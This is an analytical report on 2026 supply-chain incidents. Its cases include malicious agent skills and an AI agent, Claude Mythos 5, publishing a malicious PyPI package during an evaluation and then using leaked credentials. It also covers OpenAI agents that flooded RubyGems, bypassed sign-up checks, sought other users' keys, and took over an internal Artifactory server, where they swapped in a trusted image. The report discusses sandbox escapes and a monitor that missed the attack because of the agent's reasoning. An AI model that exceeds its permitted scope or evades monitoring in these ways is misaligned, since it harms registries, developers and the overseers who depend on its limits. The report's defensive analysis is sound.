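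The second was the finding that generative AI is changing what malicious packages look like. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* presents this as a separate observation about attackers in general, and it does not show that AI wrote the axios malware. Udinmwen's headline, that AI was giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage, conflated the two.

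Amazon can examine finished packages, but a program's style is an unreliable guide to who wrote it, especially now that honest programmers also use AI for much of their code. A package that looks AI-written could come from a skilled group saving time or from a beginner who couldn't have written it alone.

The finding matters more for defenders who look for malware by comparing new packages with known ones, because those comparisons will catch less if a model can easily rewrite the same malware for every package. TechRadar's *Amazon flags a North Korean hacker group* describes two further problems for scanners. Amazon has observed attackers splitting malicious behavior across several packages that each look harmless. Attackers could also hide text in a package to persuade an AI scanner to approve it. TechRadar describes this as a possibility, but the attempts on Claude at ambient-code and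 Datadog used much the same idea.

### Malicious skills and other attacks on AI tools

In other attacks, criminals targeted people who use AI agents. One way is to publish a malicious skill, since an agent that loads a skill may follow its instructions with all the access its user has given it.

On August 6, 2026, the security company Zenity (2026) announced that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries. Some delivered malware, and others stole data or changed the agent's settings. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that in one campaign, attackers published copies of real skills under similar names on a registry run by the software company Vercel. The copies were harmless at first, and the attackers made them malicious only after many people had installed them.

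One family of these skills had over 1.7 million installs. Zenity stresses that this is the number of downloads, not victims. Some people will have installed the same skill many times, and others may have installed it only while it was harmless.

A registry that checks a skill only at first upload would have missed this campaign. Zenity instead runs skills in an isolated environment and watches what they do, but a skill that is still harmless when tested would also pass. Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still have to delete the copies they installed.

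The security company ESET had published a broader count in July. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that out of about 900,000 skills, ESET flagged more than 3,000 as malicious, or about one in 300, and around 25,000 as suspicious. Zenity's count of "dozens" is consistent with this, because Zenity was looking for skills that evade the usual scanners. Both companies sell security products, and Zenity announced its findings together with a new scanning service.

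Attackers have also targeted AI coding tools through ordinary repositories. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own GitHub repositories after hackers planted malware. The malware stole credentials when someone opened the code in an AI coding tool. In these cases the attackers exploited what the tools run or read automatically, and did not need to use AI themselves.

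Most recently, on November 17, 2026, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a Python package for building AI agents. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) says they were designed to steal cloud and build credentials. According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), they were gone from PyPI within an hour, and the cause of the compromise was still unconfirmed.

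## Claude Mythos 5's malicious package on PyPI

On July 18, 2026, an AI agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI during a security exercise. Nobody had asked it to attack a real registry, and in its written reasoning it repeatedly described PyPI as part of a simulation. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic has a full record of what the agent wrote and did, so the AI's role is much clearer than in the criminal campaigns. Why the agent did it is less clear, and Anthropic changed its explanation between July and September.

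### An exercise left connected to the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the exercise as a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environment. According to the prompt, everything was simulated and the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. The prompt also didn't limit where the model could look. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the model could do.

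In the exercise, the model found a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company's systems to install it. Anthropic doesn't know whether the exercise's designers intended this as a solution, but finds it plausible.

Early on, the model wrote that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern because it did not recognize the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and because it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. The certificates and the date were both genuine.

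Anthropic did not notice any of this at the time. It began checking its old tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents, including this one. It notified the affected organizations on July 27, and the two it had reached by July 30 had not detected anything either.

### PyPI's sign-up checks and its removal of the package

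PyPI's checks on new accounts delayed the agent longer than any other control did. According to Anthropic's September report, the agent settled on its plan within the first 70 of its 1,881 actions but did not publish anything until about action 1,400. It spent most of the session trying to upload the package.

The checks eventually failed, though they would work better against an attacker who needed hundreds of accounts. This agent needed only one, and it kept trying long after most people would have given up. Anthropic thinks a person would also have realized while trying that the registry was real.

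After that, the agent could publish a new package from a new account without anyone's approval. Reviewing every such package by hand would be a lot of work. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) on the LiteLLM attack puts the number of new projects at 700 to 800 a day.

PyPI removed the package quickly, but accounts differ on what led to the removal. Anthropic says PyPI's own security systems removed it automatically. *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), a report in the Austrian newspaper Heute, says a cybersecurity expert in Vienna discovered the malware and warned about it. Both could be right. PyPI relies partly on outside researchers who scan new packages and report malware, so an automatic system may have acted on the expert's warning.

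The published exposure times also differ. Anthropic's July report said the package was available for roughly one hour. The September report at first said about 90 minutes, which Anthropic corrected on September 10 to less than an hour. The journalist Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, checked PyPI's public log and found that the package went into quarantine within 18 minutes of publication. Quarantine stops people from installing a package while PyPI's staff decide whether to delete it, so 18 minutes is the best estimate of how long anyone could install this one. "Roughly one hour" may have been a cautious early estimate, or it may include the time before PyPI deleted the package.

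Hakan also found 19 downloads through pip that day, while Anthropic counted 15 systems. The agent published three versions, so some systems probably downloaded more than one.

The package's name resembled that of a popular package that had almost 780,000 downloads that day. Hakan calculates that if 1% of those had gone to the malicious package by mistake, it could have stolen about 7,800 sets of credentials. But the 1% is only an illustration, and the real number of mistaken downloads may have been zero. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that deliberately install new packages to examine them.

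### The scanner that exposed working credentials

Some malicious behavior shows up only when a program runs, so security vendors deliberately install and run suspicious packages in a sandbox, an isolated environment, to see what they do. Anthropic reports that one of the 15 systems that ran the package leaked its owner's credentials, which the agent used to enter the company's live database.

The company's scanner ran unknown code in a place where that code could find working credentials and send them out. The credentials also gave access to a live database, though a scanner should need little more than permission to report its results. Fixing either problem would have greatly limited the damage. In July, Anthropic said it believed the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, even though its purpose was to find malware there.

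In *Anthropic Incident*, Sharma (2026) explains how his company, StepSecurity, tries to avoid a similar incident. It runs each package in a fresh environment that contains no useful credentials, records every outgoing connection, and destroys the environment afterward. StepSecurity runs the same kind of scanner as the affected company, but Sharma says Anthropic confirmed in writing that StepSecurity was not the victim.

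Sharma also recommends waiting before installing very new packages, and his company sells a product that enforces such a delay. He argues that the 15 systems ran this package because they treated anything on PyPI as safe. But if Anthropic is right that all 15 were scanners, a delay would have made no sense for them, because someone has to examine a new package before others can rely on the result. A delay is good advice for everyone else, since even one day would have kept the package off an ordinary company's machines.

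It isn't certain that the stolen credentials were real. Security companies sometimes plant fake ones in a honeypot, a system built to attract attackers and study them. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* notes that Anthropic did not say in July whether this was a honeypot. The September report refers to a real vendor's live database, which makes a honeypot less likely but doesn't rule it out.

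Removing the package from PyPI could not disable the stolen credentials, which only the company could revoke. After using them, the agent was preparing a second malicious package when the session ran out of time, and none of the controls it had encountered had ended the attack.

### Package names that nobody has registered

The fictional company's instructions told people to install a package that did not exist, a mistake that real companies also make. PyPI and npm generally give an unused name to the first person who asks for it. The install command fails harmlessly until somebody registers the name, and after that it installs whatever that person has published. A similar problem affected PyTorch's users in 2022. As with other deceptive names, signatures and provenance offer little protection, and there are no earlier releases to compare with the malicious one.

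Language models invent more such names. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then compared the package names that the models used or recommended with lists of existing packages. Of about 2.2 million names, 19.7% were invented, including more than 205,000 different ones. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for openly available ones. An invented name that an attacker had already registered would have counted as real, so the true rates could be slightly higher.

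An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if models suggest it again. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each. 43% of the names appeared in all ten runs, and 39% appeared in none. An attacker could therefore prompt a popular model repeatedly and register the names that recur. The models in the study are now old, and the rates for current ones may be much lower, but agents install so many packages that even a low rate could matter.

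The security researcher Bar Lanyado tested the idea by registering a name on PyPI that models often invented and uploading an empty package under it. In 2024 he reported that the package had been downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. He also found the name in the installation instructions of an Alibaba research project. Someone there had presumably copied it from a model or made the same mistake, and anyone who followed the instructions would have run whatever Lanyado chose to upload.

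In Anthropic's exercise, Mythos 5 read the package name in a document and noticed that it was unregistered. Nothing suggests that a model had invented the name. People have been able to search documentation for unregistered names for years, but the work is tedious, and agents could automate it. An organization can protect itself by checking its own instructions for unregistered package names and registering them before an attacker does.

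### July: an operational failure

In July, Anthropic considered the three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure means the model itself behaved in ways its developers did not want. Anthropic reasoned that the models had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated, because it had told them they had no internet access. It still criticized how far Mythos 5 had gone to publish the package, whatever the model believed.

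The other two incidents did not involve packages. In one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and continued after recognizing that the company was real. In the other, an unreleased research model broke into a real company's systems but stopped once it realized they were real. Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three models had behaved best.

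The operational explanation is partly right, since the package could not have reached PyPI without the open connection. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, soon reported another case that did not depend on such a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions on live systems.

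### September: biased reasoning and recklessness

By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had also searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no others as serious. It now said that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, because they were based only on what the models said they believed. It also described two problems with the models themselves, biased reasoning and recklessness. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

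Some of the best evidence of bias is that Mythos 5 could evidently recognize the real internet but hardly ever did so while it had a task to finish. Anthropic took each result the model had received during the attack, such as a web page or an error message, and showed it to a separate copy without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the attack, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, or about 1%.

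Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. When it published the package, it almost never did, although it had seen much more evidence by then. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

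To test whether the model was reckless, Anthropic edited the record and let the model continue from there. When Anthropic strengthened the evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to publishing, the share of continuations in which the model said it was real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead with the plan in about 45% of continuations with or without the stronger evidence. This result is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If the model had attacked PyPI only because it thought PyPI was fake, it should have attacked less often once it had doubts.

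When the record included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

A reminder of which systems were in bounds also worked, but only briefly. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. These results are a reason not to rely on one instruction at the start of a task that takes almost 2,000 actions. In July, Anthropic had suggested that a clear statement of scope in the prompt would probably have prevented the incidents, and it might have, since a model that starts with clear limits may never form such a plan.

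The September tests also made the research model's behavior less reassuring to Anthropic. When the company replayed the moment when that model had stopped, the model stopped within the next ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its earlier good behavior may have been luck.

Anthropic also used tools that try to interpret a model's internal activity. In 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one tool gave a sign that the model represented it as real. This would suggest that the model was hiding its doubts, but the tool can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. The company found no evidence that the model knew it was being dishonest, had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide its actions.

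Most of what is known about the model's reasoning comes from Anthropic, which built it. The company has published the record of the attack so that others can check its analysis. It also signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The agreement, which had a first term of eight weeks, covers other records and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information.

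### Simulated replications

Four incidents are too few to show how often models behave this way, so Anthropic built simulations. In one, the model could solve a capture-the-flag task only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. A second set of tests used ordinary programming tasks that the model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The table lists the models in Anthropic's order, with the newest last.

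| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to escape the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are clearly improvements on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says. But they did no better than several older models in the capture-the-flag task, so Mythos 5 looks like an exception rather than a step in a steady trend. The progress on sandbox escapes is more convincing. Anthropic says Mythos 5 was the most likely to try to escape, but Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in the company's own figures.

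Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as real-world rates. An automated auditor tries to provoke bad behavior, which probably raises the numbers, and nobody knows how often real tasks combine an impossible goal with unclear permission. Every model that did something severely harmful had first said that its surroundings were fake in some way, which was correct because they were simulated. Anthropic can't tell how many of those runs reflect bias and how many reflect a model recognizing the test.

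### Training and monitoring

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but it identified a decision that probably made it worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practiced on some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and was rewarded only for accepting failure on them. Anthropic released the version trained without those tasks because employees found it much more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference between the two. It now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

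The model may also have learned that simulations are common, because much of its training took place on imitation websites and applications. In a few of these tasks, it justified reckless actions by saying that nothing was real. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was in a sandbox "anyway". It was in a sandbox that time, but the habit is dangerous because the model can't reliably tell when it has left one.

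Anthropic then tested whether its monitoring would have caught the PyPI attack. The filters it applies to public users' requests would have blocked the exercise at the start, because the exercise openly called for hacking. New monitors that interrupt a model when it tries to leave its sandbox also caught the behavior reliably.

A third monitor, which reviews records afterward for sabotage and recklessness, would probably have missed the attack. It flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only what the agent had done and seen, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. With the research model, however, the monitor raised an alarm only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. A developer that reviews its agents' work would therefore benefit from running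 the monitor both with and without their written reasoning.

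## OpenAI's agents on RubyGems

In May 2026, unknown accounts flooded RubyGems, Ruby's package registry, with packages. The registry's staff had no record comparable to Anthropic's of the PyPI attack, and they suspended new accounts for about four days without knowing who was responsible. In September, three outside researchers attributed the flood to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been involved.

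### The flood of May 11 and 12

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) dates the agents' first package to May 5. The security company Mend.io raised the first alarm on May 11, when it flagged more than 120 new packages that did not look like normal publishing. According to the company's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, some contacted British government websites, and others seemed to be looking for weaknesses in RubyGems itself. Maciej Mensfeld, who works for Mend.io and belongs to RubyGems' security team, removed the packages once he knew they were malicious.

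Mensfeld then looked into how one attacker could publish so much so quickly, and found a flaw in how RubyGems handled accounts. Kitts and colleagues say the agents had bypassed email confirmation for new users. Mensfeld wrote fixes for the flaw and a related problem, but the attacker created thousands of accounts before RubyGems could deploy the fixes. Kitts and colleagues count more than 2,000 packages submitted on May 11 and 12.

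On May 12, RubyGems stopped accepting new users. Adlam notes in *RubyGems May Attack* that existing users could still install and publish packages. RubyGems reported the next day that the flood had stopped and that it had removed more than 500 malicious packages. It reopened registration on May 16.

The agents came back twice, with five packages on May 26 and 27 and another 83 on June 18. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the June batch took three hours.

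Sign-up checks had delayed Mythos 5 on PyPI, but on RubyGems a single flaw made them almost useless.

### Why the counts differ

Estimates of the number of packages range from about 150 to tens of thousands:

| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Socket, a security company | More than 150 | Packages that collected data from British councils |
| RubyGems | More than 500 | Malicious packages it had removed by May 13 |
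| Kitts and colleagues | More than 2,000 | Packages submitted on May 11 and 12 that they attribute to the agents |
| Mend.io | Tens of thousands | Packages that the attacker's accounts uploaded, including empty ones |

Neither Mend.io nor RubyGems has reconciled its figure with the others. Mend.io published its count while registration was still closed, and may have included uploads that RubyGems rejected or deleted almost immediately. Kitts and colleagues worked months later from publicly available packages, so they would have missed any that disappeared before someone copied them. They also counted only packages they could connect to the agents, which is hard to do when a package is empty.

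Mensfeld's role at RubyGems gave Mend.io an unusually good view of the attack, so its figure for uploads could be right. But it is an early estimate from a company that was advertising its monitoring product. RubyGems could see the attack at least as well, and it gave a far lower figure for removals. The count of 2,000 is safer to use because other people can examine the packages it is based on.

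### What defenders believed in May

RubyGems at first described the traffic as a DDoS attack, a deliberate attempt to overload a service. Mensfeld called it a "major malicious attack" and wrote that the packages were "mostly targeting us". Some people misunderstood who "us" was. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* named Mend.io as the main target, while Risky Bulletin's headline was *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff*. Marty Haught, a board member of Ruby Central, which runs RubyGems, more accurately described the incident as a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign".

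Socket studied the packages that contacted British websites and named them GemStuffer. Their code downloaded pages from local councils' websites, put them into new packages and published those on RubyGems. The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026) quotes Socket's view that the packages "do not appear designed for mass developer compromise", partly because many had few downloads or none.

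This described well what the packages did but didn't explain why, since anyone could read the same pages on the councils' own sites. Mend.io considered reconnaissance, preparation for a later attack or a distraction, and concluded from the consistent choice of targets that "Someone planned this." An AI agent working through a list of documents would produce the same consistency.

### The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's

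Kitts and colleagues had already helped expose another episode involving OpenAI's agents. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports that agents working on timed web-research tasks took over a German wiki in May. They used it to ask for answers, pool results and exchange ways around their restrictions. OpenAI confirmed that those agents were its own. Kitts and colleagues credit Jonas Wiedermann-Möller with first noticing that agents had probably also uploaded packages to RubyGems.

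Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen listed "oai" as their author, and one gave a contact address that began with "openai". This is weak evidence by itself, because publishers can type anything in these fields. The TanStack attacker, for example, used the name "claude" for an invented identity. But someone trying to frame OpenAI would probably have made sure that people noticed the connection, and Mend.io's account from May does not mention the company. Many of the names also contained words like "test" and "fetch" followed by random characters, whereas an attacker hoping to fool developers would have chosen names that resembled popular packages.

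The writing style is weaker evidence. The researchers ran some packages through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified them as entirely AI-generated. They acknowledge that this does not point to OpenAI in particular. It also does not show that an agent was in charge, since a person could have asked a model for the code, as the prt-scan attacker may have done. One comment described the code's purpose as "malicious crawler/exfil for Southwark Jan 2026 docs". A human attacker would have had little reason to write that, but a model might have added it simply to label the code.

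The files the packages targeted are better evidence, though mainly for June. The June packages targeted 49 of the same files as the wiki agents, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the two groups were unrelated. The May packages targeted different files, mostly from British local government, and Kitts and colleagues say only that these were "very similar in character". Most of the packages date from May, so the overlap in June covers only a small part of the campaign.

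The methods help to fill this gap. The address of a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily appeared in 1,397 packages. The two later batches had only 88 packages in total, so at least 1,300 of these must date from earlier in May. Other people use the same service, but few would combine it with packages named after OpenAI and a search for council agendas. The timing also fits, because Kitts and colleagues first saw OpenAI's agents try to edit a public wiki on May 11, the day the flood began.

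Willison (2026) also finds the similarity to the wiki agents most convincing, in a post named after the researchers' report, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Constantin fairly calls the evidence circumstantial, but it made OpenAI's involvement likely before the company said anything.

### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved in the May incident. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement to the news agency AFP that the systems had used RubyGems only "to gain access to the internet" for "harmless tasks and gathering public information". The company said it was still investigating what its agents do during training.

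The confirmation establishes that OpenAI's agents took part, but not how many of the packages they published. Ruby Central says it can't tell from its own evidence who was responsible, so only OpenAI's records could show whether all 2,000 packages came from its agents. The statement to AFP, as The Brussels Times reports it, doesn't mention attempts to steal keys, and its use of the word "only" is hard to reconcile with them.

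OpenAI's description of the tasks as benign is plausible, since council calendars and meeting agendas are public. But the agents got around a check to create accounts, ran code on someone else's servers and tried to obtain other people's credentials, which is unwelcome however benign the task.

This is more worrying in one respect than the PyPI incident, which happened during a hacking exercise. If OpenAI's account is right, its agents attacked a registry while doing ordinary research, so an AI developer can't prevent such incidents just by taking extra care with security exercises.

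### A documentation service is also a build system

The agents got their code to run on RubyDoc.info, a website that generates documentation for Ruby packages. The service downloads a package, reads the source code and the programmers' comments, and turns them into web pages. Adlam cites Aaron Patterson, one of Ruby's core developers, who explains that a package can include code that runs during this process. The service therefore works like a build pipeline, taking a stranger's source code, following the instructions that came with it and producing an artifact.

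RubyDoc.info ran this code in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine, but the container had internet access. The agents' code used it to fetch pages from the London boroughs of Lambeth, Southwark and Wandsworth, then published the results to RubyGems as new packages. In June, according to Constantin, the agents used packages to test ways of reaching a dataset from the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

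Kitts and colleagues don't know why the agents chose such a roundabout way to read a council agenda, because they had no access to the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI's statement suggests that the agents could not browse the web freely but could still reach RubyGems. Developers often let a restricted machine use a package registry, because programming is difficult without one. If that happened here, the registry gave the agents a way to send out requests and collect the answers.

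Mend.io wrote in May that the packages contacted government websites when someone installed them. Some may have, but the documentation service could run the agents' code without anyone installing a package. npm's new limits on install scripts would not have helped, because they protect only people who install packages. A cooldown would have suited the documentation service as poorly as it suits a malware scanner, because developers expect documentation soon after a release.

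A documentation service could instead run each package's code without internet access, or not run it at all. Cutting off the internet would probably cause few problems, because the comments and source code are already in the package. Any other service that automatically processes new packages, for example to test them or measure their size, needs the same precautions.

### The attempts to obtain other users' keys

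RubyGems users can publish with an API key, a stored credential that works like npm's tokens. Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had tried to get other people's keys through a flaw that nobody had yet reported. They don't know whether any attempt succeeded.

If the attempt had succeeded, it could have been a serious supply chain attack rather than a nuisance. RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026), published on July 22, explains that the affected type of key never expired and covered every package its owner controlled. A thief could have published a new version of a popular package, which many users would have installed automatically. The thief could also have added another owner to the package, who would have kept control after RubyGems canceled the key. Existing releases were safe because RubyGems does not let anyone change them.

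According to the advisory, a mistake in how RubyGems' delivery network stored responses could give one user's key to someone else for up to an hour. The mistake may have existed for most of the previous nine years. Luke Marshall of Truffle Security reported it on July 6, and RubyGems fixed it three days later. RubyGems then canceled all keys of this type on July 23, according to its timeline.

Limits on credentials would have contained much of the damage. Newer keys with restricted permissions and the short-lived credentials that RubyGems issues for trusted publishing did not leak through this flaw. If an account required a second login factor for publishing, a thief with only the key could not have released anything.

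Ruby Central investigated again after the September report and found no evidence that the agents had obtained anyone's key. According to Patterson's analysis, the agents' code looked for a key and, if it found none, used one already included in the package. An upload by this code therefore doesn't show that the agents had stolen anything.

This is reassuring but far from conclusive. In July, RubyGems said that its logs covered only a recent period of unspecified length, and that it records everything done with a key as the rightful owner's activity. Only the network address and the type of software could reveal a thief. The absence of complaints is somewhat better evidence, since owners might have noticed releases they had not made. The agents also had no obvious need for a stolen key if they only wanted to fetch documents, because they could create their own accounts.

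### How well detection, closure and removal worked

Mend.io's monitoring detected the campaign without matching its code to an earlier attack. This matters because an agent can easily rewrite its code for every package, but it can't publish hundreds of packages in a day without causing an unusual burst of activity. The monitoring was less successful at the start, when activity was low, and the first packages had been on RubyGems for six days by the time the campaign was detected. Mend.io argues that only real-time monitoring can catch such an attack in time, but by its own account, the heaviest publishing came after it had raised the alarm.

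Closing registration was more effective because it cut off the attacker's advantage, a supply of new accounts, faster than RubyGems could review packages or finish deploying its fixes. RubyGems still had to block the attacker's existing accounts. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported that sign-ups would stay closed until RubyGems had tightened its limits on creating accounts and turned on a web firewall to filter suspicious traffic.

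The suspension kept newcomers from opening accounts for four days. That is tolerable once, but if agents could force a registry to suspend sign-ups whenever they needed a place to put their results, new developers would be shut out each time. Suspending sign-ups also does not stop an attacker who already has a trusted account, so it would not have delayed Jia Tan or the people who took over the axios maintainer's account.

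It is less clear how well the new limits worked after registration reopened. The later batches were much smaller, which may be because the limits worked or because the agents had less to look up. The 83 packages in June averaged about one every two minutes, so a strict per-account limit should have caught them if they came from only a few accounts.

Removing the packages protected anyone who might have installed them later, but the packages' code had already run on the documentation service, and by then the agents may have read the pages they wanted.

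### Four months without a name

RubyGems closed registration on May 12, and the researchers published their report on September 11. Between those dates, the registry's staff could block accounts but did not know whom to ask to stop. If the staff had known in May, they could have contacted OpenAI before the agents returned, and OpenAI could have checked its records for the attempts to obtain users' keys.

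The delay may also have prolonged the risk to those keys, because RubyGems fixed the flaw about eight weeks after the flood. RubyGems' technical lead, Colby Swandale, wrote of the flaw, "We found this because someone told us, not because we saw it." Others besides OpenAI could have spotted it sooner, since the agents' code was in public packages and Mend.io had noticed in May that some of them were probing the registry. But a registry clearing out hundreds of junk packages has little time to study each one, whereas OpenAI could have searched its agents' records for what they had been trying to do.

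The July advisory does not mention the May campaign. If RubyGems had not yet connected the two, its staff searched their logs for misuse without knowing that someone had tried to exploit the flaw, or roughly when. Others were still treating the packages as ordinary malware. OSV's *MAL-2026-8187* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, listed one of the "oai" packages as malicious code on July 7.

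Willison notes that, according to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible. In his view, OpenAI might have been unable to find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face intrusion in July gave it reason to look, or it might have known and kept quiet, and either would be bad. The first explanation is believable because Anthropic also overlooked its PyPI incident at first, but Anthropic notified the affected organizations within days of starting to search its records.

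Registries can't rely on AI labs to come forward, so they need records good enough to investigate old attacks themselves. In November, RubyGems disclosed a separate flaw that could have let anyone with a publishing key run code on the registry's own servers. ThreatRoundup's *One Push Key Was All It Took to Run Code on RubyGems.org* (2026) reports that the maintainers examined 29,100 packages published between October 5 and November 4 and found no sign of an attack. They could not rule out earlier attempts because they had not kept logs for long enough. Nothing connects OpenAI's agents to that flaw, but in May the flood's accounts had the publishing keys needed to exploit it.

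## OpenAI's agents, an internal package repository and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the package repository that OpenAI ran for its own research systems and into the model hub Hugging Face. Both services distribute files to other machines, so an intruder in either could have poisoned files that many machines would then run. Neither company has reported evidence that the agents poisoned Hugging Face's public models. The agents did replace one trusted file in OpenAI's repository, but OpenAI found no sign that any machine ran it.

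### Why many systems trust an internal package repository

Many companies run an internal package repository so that their machines don't download packages directly from npm or PyPI. This server fetches a package from the public registry the first time someone requests it and keeps a copy for later requests. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company used JFrog Artifactory, a commercial product of this kind, to let its models install packages without contacting public registries and to make installation more reliable.

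An internal package repository usually improves security because it gives the company one place to block malicious packages. But every machine that uses the repository accepts whatever it returns under a given name. If an intruder changes the stored copy, the copy on the public registry stays the same, so nobody outside the company can notice. As on PyPI, a hash that comes from the same place as the file would not expose the swap.

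An internal repository is also easy to reach. It takes requests from the company's least trusted machines, and it needs an internet connection to fetch packages. At OpenAI, many research jobs used the same credential for it. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls this plain bad design, since OpenAI isolated its agents but let all of them reach one shared component with network access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company had tested the environment and that the agents got out by combining flaws nobody knew about. Both accounts can be true, because a service that so many machines share will eventually turn out to have an unknown flaw, and the design should have allowed for one.

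### What the agents did to Artifactory

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol.

On June 26, agents taking the test gained administrator rights over Artifactory. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5, after an outage, then rebuilt it and resumed its security tests on July 7. On July 13, agents became administrators again through a different flaw and stole the key that the server used to sign administrators' credentials. Agents in another test found the stolen key on July 19 and used it to get back in.

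An administrator can normally change the packages a repository offers, so for more than a week the agents could probably have replaced any package on the first server. OpenAI lists the user accounts, repositories and settings the agents added or changed in that period, and it mentions no altered packages. OpenAI kept the old server's storage, which would let it compare the packages with the public originals, but its report does not describe such a comparison.

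OpenAI confirmed one swap, which took place on the rebuilt server in an attack that began on July 9. An agent used another unknown flaw to make Artifactory store the agents' own container image under the name of a trusted one. The trusted image belonged to CyberGym, a security test related to ExploitGym. The agent wanted the machine it was supposed to attack to load the substitute, which would have let the agent complete its task. OpenAI says the swap played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face.

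So the agents did poison a distribution point, even if no machine fetched the substituted image. A machine would have rejected the substitute if it requested the image by its hash or required a signature from the real publisher. OpenAI does not explain how it established that no machine had fetched the image. The server's download records are the obvious evidence, but agents had administrator rights over that server from July 13, so a copy of the records kept elsewhere would be more reliable.

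JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says the company fixed the flaws for all its customers. Cloud customers were protected automatically, but those who ran their own servers, as OpenAI did, had to upgrade. Willison (2026) noted that the release notes for the fixed version credit OpenAI with finding eight separate flaws. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Models Discover Critical Software Vulnerabilities, Raising Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) gives nine, so JFrog may have added one later.

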